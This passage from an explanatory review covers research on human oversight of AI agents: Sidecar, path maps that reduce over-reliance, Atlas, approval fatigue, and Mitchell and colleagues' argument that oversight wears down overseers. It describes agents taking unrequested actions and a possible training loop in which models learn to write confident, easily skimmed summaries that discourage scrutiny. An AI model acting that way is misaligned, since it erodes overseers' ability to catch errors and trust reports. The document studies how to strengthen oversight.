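Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised from the panel what kind of game the agent was building and was able to step in. Without Sidecar, that participant had not understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

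Mental demand doubled, and not all of the extra effort was useful. People liked thinking about their task, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One designer had deliberately left the algorithms to the agent but received questions about them. She wanted to know how it had chosen the spacing and the font. Another participant felt caught in a loop because new suggestions appeared while they were still considering the last one.

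The time away from the page is a measure of behaviour, so it is stronger evidence than the ratings. But participants could look at the right page without overseeing the agent. Many paid more attention to the panel than to the code, so their view of the agent depended on what the second model listed. The researchers did not test how many important decisions the second model missed, or whether the finished videos and tools were better. Five participants also mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

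### The paths the agent did not take

Someone who comes back after the agent has finished can no longer redirect it, but can still ask what would have happened if it had made different choices. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, give the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price on the aquarium's website and the teacher approves the purchase. On arrival, she learns that the price was for state residents, and not all of her pupils qualify. Every figure she checked was correct, but she didn't know that the agent had made an assumption about where the children lived.

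A path map would have displayed the prices for residents and non-residents side by side before she bought the tickets. The agent would still have finished its search without interrupting her. She would then have seen which assumptions affected the answer and applied what only she knew.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 48 people who were familiar with statistics but not expert in it. Each considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the larger group of capuchin monkeys is more likely to win a fight. For each question, experts had specified nine defensible analyses, which gave results ranging from negative to positive. Participants gave an estimate, saw what they believed was an AI's analysis, and then gave a second estimate. For one question they saw a single result, and for the other they saw a map of three or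 nine results.

The researchers measured over-reliance by *weight of advice*, the share of the distance that people move from their first estimate towards the result they are shown:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Seeing a map lowered the weight people gave to extreme results by an average of 0.28 (plausible range 0.15 to 0.41). The standardised effect was −0.63, which the researchers class as very large. People who saw a map also ended closer to the median of the nine results.

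People took about 138 seconds longer to review the map. They rated the material 0.67 points more complex on a nine-point scale and its presentation 0.41 points more demanding. Their ratings of the mental effort that helps people learn rose by only 0.18 points, and the true change could have been zero. Nine paths seemed to reduce over-reliance a little more than three did, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

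This was a favourable test for the map because the agent's single result always came from one end of the range, where seeing the others was most likely to change someone's mind. A result near the middle would have left less to correct. People who moved towards the median became less dependent on one set of choices, but not necessarily more accurate, since all nine analyses were defensible.

Still, the participants would probably not have found the alternatives by themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or statistical model. The experts in Anthropic's trial mostly adopted the option their agent favoured, and they had seldom heard the case for the other one. A map would at least have shown them that the choice affected the answer.

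In practice, an agent would have to produce the alternatives on the map. In this study, human experts produced them, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would include the ones that matter to a particular user. Running nine analyses also takes more computation than running one, and some tasks can't be repeated to compare results. For example, an agent can look up several ticket prices, but it shouldn't buy several sets of tickets.

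A display of the agent's choices doesn't always add work. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed one, Atlas, for research projects that an agent may pursue for hours. It draws the project as a tree that shows which directions the agent followed, postponed or ruled out, and why. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long project with Atlas and another with an ordinary workspace containing the conversation and the files. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and their workload substantially lower.

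The two results differ partly because they come from different comparisons. People without a path map had one short answer to read, while people without Atlas had a full transcript and a large collection of files. A summary of the agent's choices saves effort for people who would otherwise search the records for those choices, but adds effort for people who would otherwise accept the result.

### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

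Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better tools will be enough. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising agents tires people and gives them less practice at the work, which makes them worse at the supervision that keeps the agents safe. Developers could unintentionally make the problem worse by counting tired users' quick approvals of plans as successes when training the next model. That model could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would give the next user even less reason to look closely.

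The fall in refusals during Anthropic's test and the practitioners' own accounts support the claim that attention fades. Neither shows a lasting loss of ability, because someone who approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it may read the first one carefully the next morning. For evidence of lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other uses of AI and automation. They present the training loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet observed all of it.

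One proposal is that designers ask for approval less often and at better moments, so that trivial requests don't tire people. Yan's study gives this some support. When model review removed almost half the prompts, people still blocked nearly as many unrequested actions as those who saw every prompt. But fewer prompts didn't make them more selective, and they approved 46% of the unrequested actions. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue was probably not the main reason for those approvals.

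The timing of checks may matter as well as their number. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Zhou and colleagues found that 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished task. An early check can stop a mistake from affecting later steps. But this preference doesn't show that the checks work, since people in Yan's study also said they preferred to be asked, even though asking protected them poorly.

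Another response is to have the system block risky actions by default, so that less depends on people's attention. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did. In Yan's simulation, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions without blocking anything the user had asked for. Yet only ten of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". A default set by the designer would have protected more of them, but unless they could make an exception, it would also have prevented some from letting the assistant read their bank records when they wanted it to.

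Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what agents may do without approval, automatic checks where no judgement is needed, and reviews of completed batches. But they disagree that such tools are enough on their own. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate supervisors, have people regularly do the work without AI, and plant errors to see whether anyone notices. They admit that recording how long people take to review something is a form of workplace surveillance. Their position paper proposes these measures but does not test them together.

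Requiring people to record their own view before they see the agent's is the proposal that most directly addresses the results of Anthropic's trial, where the agent usually stated its preference first. It also removes some of the benefit of delegating, because someone who has to choose a statistical method before the agent suggests one must already know enough to choose.

### What the extra thinking costs

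Nearly all the experiments on these remedies were short. Yan's participants supervised one simulated day, and the sessions with Sidecar and the path maps lasted about an hour. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) observed 12 employees of a technology company for an hour each as they used Magentic-UI for the first time. In the main exceptions, seven researchers used Cocoa for a week and six people took part in an exploratory trial of Atlas.

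The effects could grow or shrink over months of use. People might learn to read a path map in 20 seconds, or learn to ignore it as they have learned to ignore approval prompts. Short sessions also can't show whether a design preserves people's skills, which is Mitchell and colleagues' main worry.

Companies may not run the longer tests, because the short ones already give them a reason to leave such features out. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers mostly judge agents by speed, accuracy and how much work they complete. Anything that makes people stop and think counts against an agent on speed and work completed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, but two-thirds of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants preferred the map even though it took longer and was harder to use.

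Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the decision. If a path map adds 138 seconds to each review and changes one decision in 20, people spend 46 extra minutes reviewing for each decision changed. That would be well worth it when a board is deciding whether to extend a service to every farm in a cooperative, but far too long when an assistant is accepting a meeting. A company that compares only average completion times would see the same 138-second increase in both cases and would not measure the value of the changed decision.
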